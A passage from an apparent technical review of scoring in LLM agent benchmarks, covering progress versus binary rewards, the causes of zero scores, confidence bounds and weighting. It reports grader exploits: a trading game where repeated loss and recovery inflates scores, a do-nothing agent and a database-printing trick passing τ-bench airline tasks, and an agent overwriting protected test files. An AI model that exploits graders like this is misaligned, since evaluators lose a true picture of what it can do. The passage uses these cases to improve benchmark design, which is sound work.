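Many environments had their own partial rewards before 2024, but with no common standard. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced one measure, the progress rate, for nine environments. Where a task has a clear target state, such as a finished spreadsheet, they score how closely the current state resembles it. Elsewhere they split the goal into $K$ subgoals and count how many the agent has reached:

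$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k).$$

Here $s_i$ is the state after step $i$, and $f$ is 1 if that state matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. In one ALFWorld task, the agent must put a clean egg in the microwave. The four subgoals are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave, so opening the fridge earns 25%. The maximum in the formula means an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes the work.

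Ma and colleagues labelled the subgoals by hand and used text patterns to detect when an agent reached one. The method needs a single sequence of subgoals for each task, so they edited the roughly 5% of problems that didn't have one. They also replaced ScienceWorld's own subgoals, which they considered too sparse and unevenly weighted, and shortened the Jericho games to at most 15 subgoals. A ScienceWorld or Jericho score in AgentBoard therefore can't be compared with one in TALES.

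To check the progress rate, four of the authors rated 60 episodes from each of eight environments as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% complete, without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 in every environment. This is good evidence that the progress rate agrees with the judgment of people who know the tasks well, though the test would have been stronger with raters who hadn't helped design the benchmark. The correlation doesn't show that a task at 50% is worth half as much as a finished one.

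The main finding was that models with similar success rates could differ in progress rate. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. In four of the nine environments, neither model completed a task, so only the progress rate could separate them. About 60% of Mistral's lead in progress came from two environments, ScienceWorld and a set of database queries.

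Ma and colleagues conclude that progress is the more informative measure, but their WebShop results are an exception. Fourteen of the nineteen models have WebShop progress rates between 71.7% and 76.5%, while their success rates range from 11.6% to 39.0%. A shopping agent can apparently get most of the credit for a product that roughly fits the request, so the success rate separates the models better.

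The two measures can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% to 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% to 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks with tools. They treat this as a quirk that distorts the success rate, but a user waiting for an answer could reasonably count it as a failure.

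### The same runs scored both ways

More recent benchmarks often publish both scores for the same runs. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments with between 5 and 12 acceptance criteria each. A language model wrote the criteria, and ordinary programs check them. A run succeeds if its final state meets all $n$ criteria. Its progress is

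$$\rho = \frac{\ell}{n},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of criteria met, in order, before the first one that fails.

The order of the criteria can greatly affect an agent's progress score. In one assignment with seven criteria, an agent has to restore colleagues' lost work to a code repository and remove leaked passwords from its history. If it cleans the history first, it permanently destroys the lost work and can't meet the fourth criterion. Even if it met the other six, its progress would be 3/7, or 43%, because only the criteria before the first unmet one count. Counting all the met criteria regardless of order would give it 86%.

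The table below gives both scores for some of the models in MettleBench and OSWorld 2.0. The last column is calculated from the other two. A completed task has 100% progress, so average progress equals the success rate plus the credit earned on unfinished tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Success (%) | Progress (%) | Progress on unfinished tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 81.4 | 50.8 |
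| MettleBench | GLM-5.1 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 38.1 |
| MettleBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.8 | 63.6 | 41.5 |
| MettleBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7 | 64.6 | 46.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash completes more assignments than GPT-5.4 mini but scores lower on progress, because GPT-5.4 mini gets further on the assignments it fails. This reversal is weak evidence because both gaps are small. The models are one point apart on progress, and when Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini three times, its progress score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The gap in success is three or four assignments out of 82. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek has a modest lead in success and that the two are level on progress. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 is more convincing, at 2.4 points on success and 6.3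 on progress.

The same pattern appears in the June results for OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 matches Claude Opus 4.7 on progress but completes fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 has since reached a success rate of 44.3% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

All these comparisons use the same agents, tasks and runs and change only the scoring rule, so any difference between the two columns must come from the rule. This isn't true when a benchmark uses one rule for some environments and the other rule for others.

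### Comparing binary environments with other environments

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate small game-like environments from 100 themes. Sixty-five environments passed automatic checks, and the researchers chose 36 that were varied and neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. This set, AutoEnv-36, has 18 environments with binary rewards and 18 with accumulative rewards, where the score is the total reward the agent collects in an episode divided by an estimate of the maximum.

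| Model | 18 binary environments (%) | 18 accumulative environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5 | 56.3 | 37.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Average | 40.1 | 32.3 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores are higher in the binary half because the rewards there are simpler to trigger. The averages can't establish this, because the two halves contain different environments and the binary ones may have easier puzzles. The percentages also measure different things. In the binary half, 40.1% means success in about four episodes out of ten, while 32.3% in the accumulative half is a share of an estimated maximum. If every estimate were a quarter lower, the 32.3% would become about 43%, and the accumulative half would look easier.

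The estimates of the maximum scores are rough. In a trading game called InterDimension, GPT-5 scored 138.8% of the estimated maximum. Capping that one score at 100% would lower GPT-5's average for the accumulative half from 37.4 to 35.2 and move it from first place to third.

The difference between the halves also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven, scores twice as high in the accumulative half, while Kimi K2 scores about the same in both. Binary scores range from 8 to 61, but accumulative scores range only from 16 to 37. The five-subgoal arithmetic predicts a pattern like this, because the binary rule widens the gap between weak and strong agents. But maximum estimates that are too high would also narrow the range of accumulative scores, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right either.

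A second comparison in AutoEnv-36 shows that such group averages can mislead. Eight environments describe their rules in reverse, so that poison restores health, for example, and water reduces it. The models averaged 40.7% in these eight and 34.9% in the 28 environments with normal wording, even though reversed rules should make an environment harder.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the wording directly. They took three environments with normal descriptions and reversed what the agent saw, without changing the rules or rewards. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.0%, 53.3% and 32.4% in the normal versions, and 26.7%, 0% and 8.6% in the reversed ones. The second environment was a simplified version of the original, so that comparison isn't exact, and three environments with one model are too few to measure the effect precisely. But the scores fell in all three, so the reversed wording is unlikely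 to have helped. Scores were probably higher in the eight reversed environments because those environments were easier in other ways.

The same problem affects any comparison between column averages. The equivalent test for rewards would score the same episodes under both rules, but nobody ran it. Without that test, readers can learn little about binary rewards from the 7.8-point gap between the two halves of AutoEnv-36.

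### The case for each rule

The main argument for binary scoring is that an almost finished job can be worthless. In one MettleBench assignment, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and then made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. It met nine of the ten criteria, but someone who needed those files might have preferred an agent that did nothing.

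Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about software in *ProgramBench*. Agents receive a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. A typical task has 770 hidden tests, and the main score counts only tasks where the agent's program passes every test. Yang and colleagues argue that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is an unreliable guide to how much of the program works.

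Progress scores also give agents more ways to earn credit they don't deserve. GPT-5's 138.8% came from a game that rewards every increase in profit and never subtracts losses, so an agent can score well by repeatedly losing money and winning it back. Binary checks can have loopholes too. *OSWorld 2.0* warns of a task that calls for the shortest walking route, but whose check covers only the places along the way, so a driving route would pass. But 27 checkpoints per job leave more room for such loopholes than a single final check.

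The value of each part is also partly arbitrary. If all subgoals count equally, splitting one into two doubles its weight. The rule for combining the parts affects the score as well, and more than one rule is defensible. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, marks some checkpoints as critical. Under a rule from the earlier benchmark Mind2Web 2, failing any critical checkpoint reduces the score for that part of the task to 0. An agent that added a required circle to a slide but put it in the wrong place would get nothing for that part. *PPT-Eval* changes the rule so that this agent gets some credit.

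The main argument for partial credit is that binary scoring can give every model the same score. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on ProgramBench in May 2026, and all nine scored 0%. The models differed considerably in how many tests they passed, and Yang and colleagues accept that measure for comparing models. They also report the share of tasks in which a model passes at least 95% of the tests. The top three models score 3.0%, 2.5% and 1.6% on this measure, and the other six score 0%.

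A threshold like this is a compromise between the two rules, and its value has a large effect. If the five-subgoal task required only four subgoals, the agents at 0.3 and 0.4 would succeed 3% and 9% of the time, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 would succeed 74% and 92% of the time. The gap between the two strong agents would shrink from 26 points to 18, while the gap between the two weak ones would grow from one point to nearly six.

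In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) make the threshold an explicit setting. They write subgoals as plain sentences, and a language model reads the episode log and judges whether the agent met each one. This makes partial credit much easier to add to a new environment. The judge can be wrong, so they run it several times and take the majority verdict. Their formula for the variance of judged progress treats the verdicts on different subgoals as independent. If the judge tends to misread whole episodes, its errors will be correlated, and with five equally uncertain subgoals the true variance could be up to five times as large as the formula gives.

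The better scoring rule depends on what happens to unfinished work. If a person will check and complete it, partial credit better reflects the work's value, provided the agent hasn't damaged anything. The success rate is the better guide if the agent submits its work without review. OSWorld 2.0 uses success as its main score but also publishes partial credit, so readers can use whichever fits their case.

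### Averaging both kinds of score

Many suites score some environments as all-or-nothing and others with partial credit, then average the results. Suppose a table has one binary environment and one with a progress score, each with five independent subgoals. One strong agent has a reliability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second, and another has the reverse. Two weak agents have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, swapped in the same way.

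| Agent (reliability in binary / progress environment) | Binary score | Progress score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent A (0.9 / 0.7) | 59.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Strong agent B (0.7 / 0.9) | 16.8 | 90.0 | 53.4 |
| Weak agent C (0.4 / 0.2) | 1.0 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Weak agent D (0.2 / 0.4) | 0.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

The two agents in each pair are equally reliable overall. In the strong pair, the agent that is better in the binary environment wins by 11 points. In the weak pair, the agent that is better in the progress environment wins by almost 10. The formula weights the two columns equally, but the binary column affects the ranking of strong agents more, and the progress column affects the ranking of weak agents more.

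An average of this kind can also hide the source of a change. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment and tested them in four others. Two of the five, WebShop and BabyAI, give partial rewards, and the other three give binary ones. After training in BabyAI, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 3.2 points in the other four environments. The average fell because the model lost 18.3 points in WebShop; it gained an average of 1.8 points in the three binary environments. The WebShop figure alone doesn't show whether the model bought worse products or stopped completing purchases.

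In TALES, mixing all-or-nothing scores with partial credit is enough to decide a close ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra's tiny lead over GPT-5.1 depends on ALFWorld, the only binary column, where GPT-5.1 failed the equivalent of one chore in twelve and received no credit for those failures. If it had received credit for an average of about 11% progress on them, the two models would be tied. For comparison, AgentBoard gives 25% credit for opening the fridge in its version of the egg chore.

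## What a zero in the table can mean

Twenty-six of the 76 configurations in TALES score 0.0 in ALFWorld, which gives no credit for an unfinished chore. The same 26 score between 2.3 and 30.5 in ScienceWorld. The weakest of them score close to zero in every environment, while Claude Haiku 4.5, also one of the 26, scores 35.5 in TextWorld and 54.3 in TextWorldExpress. The 26 zeros probably don't all have the same cause.

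There are at least seven possible causes, and telling them apart usually takes evidence from outside the table:

| Cause of the zero | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't do the task | Its transcripts show valid actions that lead nowhere, while other agents succeed under the same conditions |
| The agent makes progress, but the reward is binary | A progress score for the same episodes is above zero |
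| The agent runs out of steps | It is still advancing at the limit, and a longer run succeeds |
| The harness can't use the agent's output | Transcripts contain many rejected commands, and changing only the interface raises the score |
| The environment or grader is broken | A known solution fails too, or every model fails an easy task |
| There are too few episodes | A confidence interval for the success rate reaches well above zero |
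| The run is missing | Logs contain service errors or no actions at all |

Several causes can apply at once. An agent that sends malformed commands for 100 steps also runs out of steps.

### The 26 zeros in ALFWorld

Some of these causes are easy to rule out for ALFWorld. Nine configurations complete all 12 chores in every run, so the chores are possible and the grader accepts correct solutions. Each of the 26 configurations has its full set of episodes, so no runs are missing. The step limit is also an unlikely cause, since it is many times longer than the known solutions.

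The remaining explanations for a zero are inability, unrewarded progress and trouble with the interface. ALFWorld's interface is unusually hard to learn. It accepts only exact commands and returns the same message, "Nothing happens", whether the wording was wrong or the action was impossible. The original version also showed images, which made up for the missing explanations. A text-only agent might know that the apple belongs in the fridge but never find the command to put it there.

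A training experiment supports this explanation. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without a list of currently permitted actions in its prompt. The list greatly improved results in ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress, the two frameworks that require exact wording. It brought no similar gain in TextWorld and made results worse in ScienceWorld. The experiment used only one small model, and training may change how the model uses the list, but the pattern is consistent with finding valid commands being a large part of the difficulty in ALFWorld.

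Researchers could look for unrewarded progress by applying subgoals like AgentBoard's to the saved episodes, without rerunning any model. Cui and colleagues already replay saved episodes to detect two kinds of mistake. One detector flags an agent that keeps repeating a command after the game rejects it. The other flags a command that refers to something out of reach, and records whether the object never existed, no longer exists or is in another room. The median configuration makes 32 such mistakes per game, and the top ten average between 4.4 and 9.5. They have no detector for bad planning, because an agent wandering without a plan looks much like one exploring sensibly.

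Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest ScienceWorld score of the 26, and its zero is the most puzzling. It makes 17.1 of these mistakes per game across the suite, while GPT-4o makes 32.7 and still completes 56.7% of its ALFWorld episodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the same developer, scores 26.7 in ALFWorld and beats Haiku 4.5 by 94.9 to 35.5 in TextWorld and 67.3 to 30.5 in ScienceWorld. When a newer model falls this far behind an older one, a poor fit with the harness is at least as plausible as a lack of ability. Cui and colleagues have released the transcripts, so anyone can check for the cause.

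Even a row of zeros doesn't establish that a model can't do the tasks. Phi-3-medium scores 0 in TextWorld and TextWorldExpress as well, so it fails even the Simon Says games. But TALES sends the model's reply to the game word for word, so a model that picked the right commands could also fail Simon Says if it wrapped each one in a sentence of explanation.

### Output that the harness can't use

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.8 in Jericho, the model often invented the game's replies when it didn't have the action tool, and its score on matched runs was about 86% lower. It still kept a few points because Jericho awards them along the way. In an environment with binary rewards, the same output problem could easily have produced a 0.

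The comparison is informative because the model and the games stayed the same while the interface changed. Most of the loss for Opus 4.8 probably comes from the invented replies. The tool could have helped for another reason, such as making commands easier to format, but it raised the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't need it, only from 60.4 to 61.2.

The size of the loss is less certain. At 100 steps per episode, the 1,100 responses in the audit would fill only eleven episodes. With the tool, the model also scored 38.9% on the matched runs, more than twice its 17.3% for the whole Jericho column, so those runs probably came from easier games. The loss in points must be smaller across the full column.

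Cui and colleagues chose not to extract the first command from each reply, because that would give one model special help. Someone using Opus 4.8 with the plain-text harness would get the same poor results, so its score of 5.3% without the tool is fair for that combination, but it is a poor estimate of how well the model plays text adventures.

Reporting how each episode ended makes such problems easier to find. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, sorted the episodes of 27 models into five outcomes:

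- The task ended normally.
- The history outgrew the amount of text the model could take in.
- The agent broke the required output format.
- The agent used the right format but chose an invalid action.
- The agent reached the turn limit or began repeating itself.

Four of the eight environments have nearly the same average score across the models, but very different outcomes:

| Environment | Average score | Ended normally (%) | Invalid format (%) | Invalid action (%) | Turn limit or repetition (%) |
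|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 13.0 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| ALFWorld | 13.0 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |

In the operating-system tasks, three quarters of the episodes ended normally but only about one in ten succeeded, so most failures were wrong answers. In ALFWorld, the share that ended normally almost equals the success rate, so nearly every agent that got to the end of a chore had done it correctly. Most of the others had chosen an action that the environment didn't allow, even though AgentBench, unlike TALES, lists the available actions at every turn.

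The database tasks checked the format strictly and didn't allow retries. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models fell back on a similar format from their training. More turns wouldn't have helped those agents, but a more lenient parser might have. In the knowledge-graph tasks, more turns might have helped, though the agents that ran out of turns include both those still making progress and those that were stuck.

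The percentages come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to current ones, but the method of reporting is still worth copying. It is most useful when researchers also publish the outcomes for each model, as Liu and colleagues do in an appendix. Claude 2 came second overall in AgentBench but scored 0.0 in web browsing, where its predecessor scored 25.0 and each of the other 26 models scored at least 1.0. The zero is much more likely to reflect a problem with Claude 2's output than an inability to do the task, and readers can look for such a problem in the outcomes for that model.

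### Broken tasks and missing runs

If every model scores 0 on a task, the task may be impossible. The quickest way to check is to run a known solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends providing a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the set-up and the grader work. It also recommends inspecting odd results, such as agents that fail consistently on easy tasks. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes these and other tests.

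A task can also break after publication. In the Chrome section of the original OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. The grader looked for page elements that no longer existed, so an agent could do a task correctly and still get 0. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The 13 tasks are worth 28 points in total, so the estimate implies that UI-TARS would have passed all of them, and the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

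A whole column of zeros doesn't prove that anything is broken. On ProgramBench, all nine models' zeros came from the strict scoring rule.

Missing runs are harder to notice, because a table can show them as ordinary zeros. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested two Gemini 1.5 models in TextWorld, but Google's service often refused to respond because it flagged harmless game text as unsafe. The researchers couldn't complete the runs, so they entered both models as 0%. The text explains this, but the table shows "0.00 ± 0.00", the same entry a model would get for playing all 60 games without earning a point.

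That entry also affects the overall ranking. With the TextWorld zero, Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 14.6% over the six environments, just behind Llama 3.1 8B at 15.1%. Over the other five environments, Gemini leads by 17.6% to 17.0%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but the order depends on a safety filter unrelated to playing the game.

Cui and colleagues instead excluded two runs of ScienceWorld's genetics tasks in which the model returned no action at any step, and noted this under the table. Counting them as zeros would have lowered a model's ScienceWorld score by at most 1.3 points. Exclusion is the right choice if the connection failed. If the model produced nothing, a 0 would be fairer, because a user would have got nothing either. The note lets readers judge for themselves, as does the blank in the TALES table for an environment in which a model wasn't tested. Zhu and colleagues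 recommend detecting service interruptions during a run and stopping the evaluation, which would keep many of these zeros out of the table.

### What zero successes can rule out

Even when every episode is valid, an agent with no successes may have a success rate above zero. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent episodes. The chance that it fails all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

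$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no successes, $\hat p$ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

| Episodes, all failed | One-sided upper bound | Wilson interval |
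|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0–43% |
| 10 | 26% | 0–28% |
| 12 | 22% | 0–24% |
| 60 | 5% | 0–6% |

An agent that fails all ten of its episodes could still have a success rate of about 25%. If it fails all of 60 independent episodes, its success rate is almost certainly below 6%.

An ALFWorld zero in TALES comes from 60 episodes, but each configuration plays the same 12 games five times, so the episodes aren't independent. Where the model allows it, Cui and colleagues also set the temperature (which controls the randomness in its choice of words) to 0, so five runs of a game can be nearly identical. Llama 4 Scout, one of the 26, shows no variation between seeds in any framework, even in TextWorldExpress, where it scores 68.4, so its five ALFWorld runs provide about as much information as one. With 12 trials instead of 60, the Wilson interval for a zero extends to 24%.

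Llama 4 Maverick shows the same problem with a score above zero. Its 8.3% in ALFWorld is five successes in 60 episodes. Since its results don't vary between seeds either, it must have completed one chore in all five runs and none of the other 11 in any run.

Most models fall somewhere between full repetition and full independence. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same game, five runs of each of 12 games are worth roughly

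$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1+4\rho}$$

independent episodes. With $\rho = 0.5$ this gives 20, and the Wilson interval extends to 16%. A model that always fails provides no way to estimate $\rho$ from its own ALFWorld results, so the cautious choice is to count the games, not the episodes.

The number of trials also depends on the question. If Llama 4 Scout played the same 12 games again, it would almost certainly score 0 again. How it would do on other household chores is much less certain, and answering that would take more games, not more seeds. Even 12 may overstate the number of trials for that question, because the games cover six kinds of chore with two examples of each.

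Chance can also explain the difference between a zero and a very low score. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash each score 1.7 in ALFWorld, which is one success in 60 episodes. An agent with a true success rate of 1.7% would fail all 60 episodes 36% of the time, even if the episodes were independent. So these scores aren't good evidence that either model is better at household chores than the 26 models that scored zero.

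### Why "0.00 ± 0.00" doesn't mean certainty

BALROG also includes NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. In the 2024 results for text-only play, seven of the 13 models scored "0.00 ± 0.00". The second number is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Each model played five games. If all five scores are 0, the standard deviation and standard error are also 0, but the same would be true after only two games. The formula estimates uncertainty from the differences between runs, so it gives no useful answer when all the scores are the same.

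Two other models scored "0.37 ± 0.37". The mean and the standard error are always equal when only one game out of five has a score above zero, so each model probably made progress in a single game, and that game accounts for the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.00. By the one-sided bound above, a model with five zeros could still make progress in up to 45% of its games.

A zero in NetHack also covers a wider range of play than it seems to. Paglieri and colleagues base the score on how likely a human player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level, and they set the first level of each at 0%. A model could explore the entire first dungeon level, collect useful equipment and still score 0.

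The transcripts suggest another possible cause. Models often left the dungeon by the upward stairs soon after starting, which ends the game immediately. Most of the models asked about this in a separate conversation knew that it would end the game. A model with this habit may get 0 without facing any of the difficulties the benchmark is meant to test. Its score would still be correct, but preventing that one move might raise it more than better planning would.

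### When doing nothing scores above zero

A score above zero also doesn't necessarily show ability. Zhu and colleagues tested, on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The do-nothing agent passed because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct response is to refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. In a few other tasks, the grader looks for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Combining both tricks raises the airline score to 40%.

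An agent could therefore score 38% in the airline column by refusing every impossible request and failing everything else, or by completing 61% of the possible tasks and wrongly granting every impossible request. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately would distinguish these two cases. To distinguish a correct refusal from silence, the grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

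The score an agent can get by doing nothing may differ between columns of the same benchmark. In τ-bench's retail tasks, only 6% of the requests are impossible, so a score of 10% is slightly better than doing nothing, while in the airline column 10% is much worse than doing nothing. Researchers can show this by running a do-nothing agent in every environment and giving it a row in the table.

The same test would show whether 2.3 is the floor in ScienceWorld, as it appears to be. Five configurations score exactly 2.3 there, with no variation between seeds. If an agent that did nothing, or chose its actions at random, also scored 2.3, readers could treat that score as equivalent to zero.

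## What equal weighting does to the overall average

Every overall average gives each column a weight. People call an average "unweighted" when the weights are equal, but a benchmark suite can make them equal across tasks or across environments. TALES gives each of its 122 tasks the same weight, while many other suites give each environment the same weight, however many tasks it has.

A model's task-weighted average is its expected score on a game picked at random from the 122 in TALES. Its framework-weighted average is its expected score if you randomly pick one of the five frameworks and then a game within it. Picking a game directly gives Jericho a 44% chance and ALFWorld a 10% chance, while picking a framework first gives each of them a 20% chance.

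*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) weights each benchmark equally, regardless of how many metrics it has. It also warns that the models' ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

### Reweighting the TALES table

The gap between two models $a$ and $b$ is the weighted sum of their gaps in the individual columns:

$$A_a - A_b = \sum_j w_j\,(s_{aj} - s_{bj}).$$

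OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, has a TALES score of 44.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 43.5. With equal framework weights, o1 scores 57.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 64.0. The formula shows where the reversal comes from:

| | o1 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o1's lead | Lead × task weight | Lead × framework weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 97.8 | 100.0 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| TextWorldExpress | 70.2 | 71.4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
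| ALFWorld | 28.3 | 83.3 | −55.0 | −5.4 | −11.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 80.1 | 56.7 | +23.4 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Jericho | 10.3 | 8.6 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 | −6.7 |

(Some totals in this section differ by 0.1 from the sum of the printed numbers because of rounding.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores far higher than o1 on the household chores in ALFWorld, while o1 scores higher on the science tasks in ScienceWorld. If every task counts equally, o1's lead in ScienceWorld slightly outweighs its deficit in ALFWorld, because ScienceWorld has 30 tasks and ALFWorld has 12. If every framework counts equally, the deficit counts for more than twice as much as the lead. Jericho has the most tasks but hardly affects the comparison, because the two models are only 1.7 points apart there.

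Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes measuring how fragile a lead is by finding the smallest shift of weight between groups of tasks that would erase it. For o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving about one percentage point of weight from ScienceWorld to ALFWorld would erase the lead. Adding two ALFWorld tasks would also reverse their order, if both models kept their success rates.

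Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra is much more robust. Erasing it would take a shift of about 47 percentage points, nearly all of it towards ScienceWorld, the only column where Terra is ahead. But the source of the lead depends on the weights:

| | Claude Fable 5's lead | Lead × task weight | Lead × framework weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| TextWorldExpress | +18.1 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
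| ALFWorld | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScienceWorld | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Jericho | +8.3 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Total | | +5.8 | +5.3 |

With task weights, 63% of the lead comes from Jericho, so Claude Fable 5 seems to be ahead mainly because it plays long, human-written games better. With framework weights, 69% of the lead comes from TextWorldExpress, where most of the tasks are versions of Simon Says. The totals are similar, but the two weightings make the better model seem good at different things.

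Weighting also matters within a single column. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair problems, drawn unevenly from 12 code repositories. Huang recalculated the scores of 134 submissions with equal weight for each repository, and some moved by as much as 12 points. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus, which had tied for the highest score, fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. The new leader, TRAE, fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%. The reweighting shows that the original order depended partly on how many problems came from each repository. It doesn't show that TRAE is better, because the gap between the two agents is well within the margin of error under both weightings.

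### Weight and spread

A column with a large weight can have little effect on a ranking if the models score about the same in it. A rough measure of a column's influence is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. The table below uses the standard deviation as the spread, first across all 76 TALES configurations and then across the top ten:

| | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
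|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task weight | 8% | 13% | 10% | 25% | 44% |
| Spread, all 76 | 36.8 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| Weight × spread | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Spread, top ten | 0.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Weight × spread | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Across all 76 configurations, Jericho has the smallest influence on the overall average even though it has the largest weight, because its scores run only from 0.3 to 22.8, while those in the other columns run from near zero to near 100. Among the top ten, Jericho has the most influence, because the strongest models have nearly reached the maximum in the other columns.

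The exact version of this calculation also includes $r_j$, the correlation between column $j$ and the overall average. With $\sigma_j$ for the spread of the column, the spread of the average is

$$\sigma_A = \sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j\,r_j.$$

By this formula, Jericho accounts for 12% of the spread in TALES scores across all 76 configurations and 52% among the top ten, though its weight is 44% in both cases. A column's effect on the ranking therefore depends on which models a reader is comparing.

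Environments with equal weight can still have unequal influence on the average. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained small models in ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks, and reported the plain mean of the three success rates. For Qwen2.5-3B, their method's mean was 5.8 points higher than a standard method's. The gain was 11.9 points in ALFWorld, 2.7 in WebShop and 2.8 in the database tasks, so ALFWorld supplied 68% of the overall improvement with a third of the weight. Across the six training methods they compared, success rates ranged from 68.1% to 80.5% in ALFWorld, but varied by only about three points in each of the other two. A method that helped only in ALFWorld could therefore do well on this average, though theirs improved all three success rates.

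Some researchers choose weights to offset such differences. *CoEvoBench* (2026), in which language models try to improve agent systems, measures the gap between a weak and a strong reference system's scores on each of its five benchmarks and makes each benchmark's weight inversely proportional to that gap. The customer-service benchmark has the largest gap and gets 7% of the weight, while a function-calling benchmark has the smallest and gets 29%. Improving from the weak system's score to the strong system's therefore adds the same amount to the average on every benchmark.

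Equal influence isn't always the right goal, though. A task that two models do equally well should not affect which one ranks higher, and a gap of 55 percentage points in household chores completed should count for more than a gap of two points. The spread in scores is misleading only when it comes from how the benchmark measures performance. This is partly true of Jericho, where the 100-step limit compresses the scores. Raising the limit to 500 steps doubles GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 there, so with the same 44% weight, Jericho's contribution to the gap between their averages would double too.

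### Columns where the models tie

The top seven configurations in TALES all score 100 in both TextWorld and ALFWorld. These two columns can't change the order of the seven, but they do make the gaps between them look smaller. Suppose two models both score $c$ in a column with weight $w$, and let $B_a$ and $B_b$ be their averages over the other columns. Then

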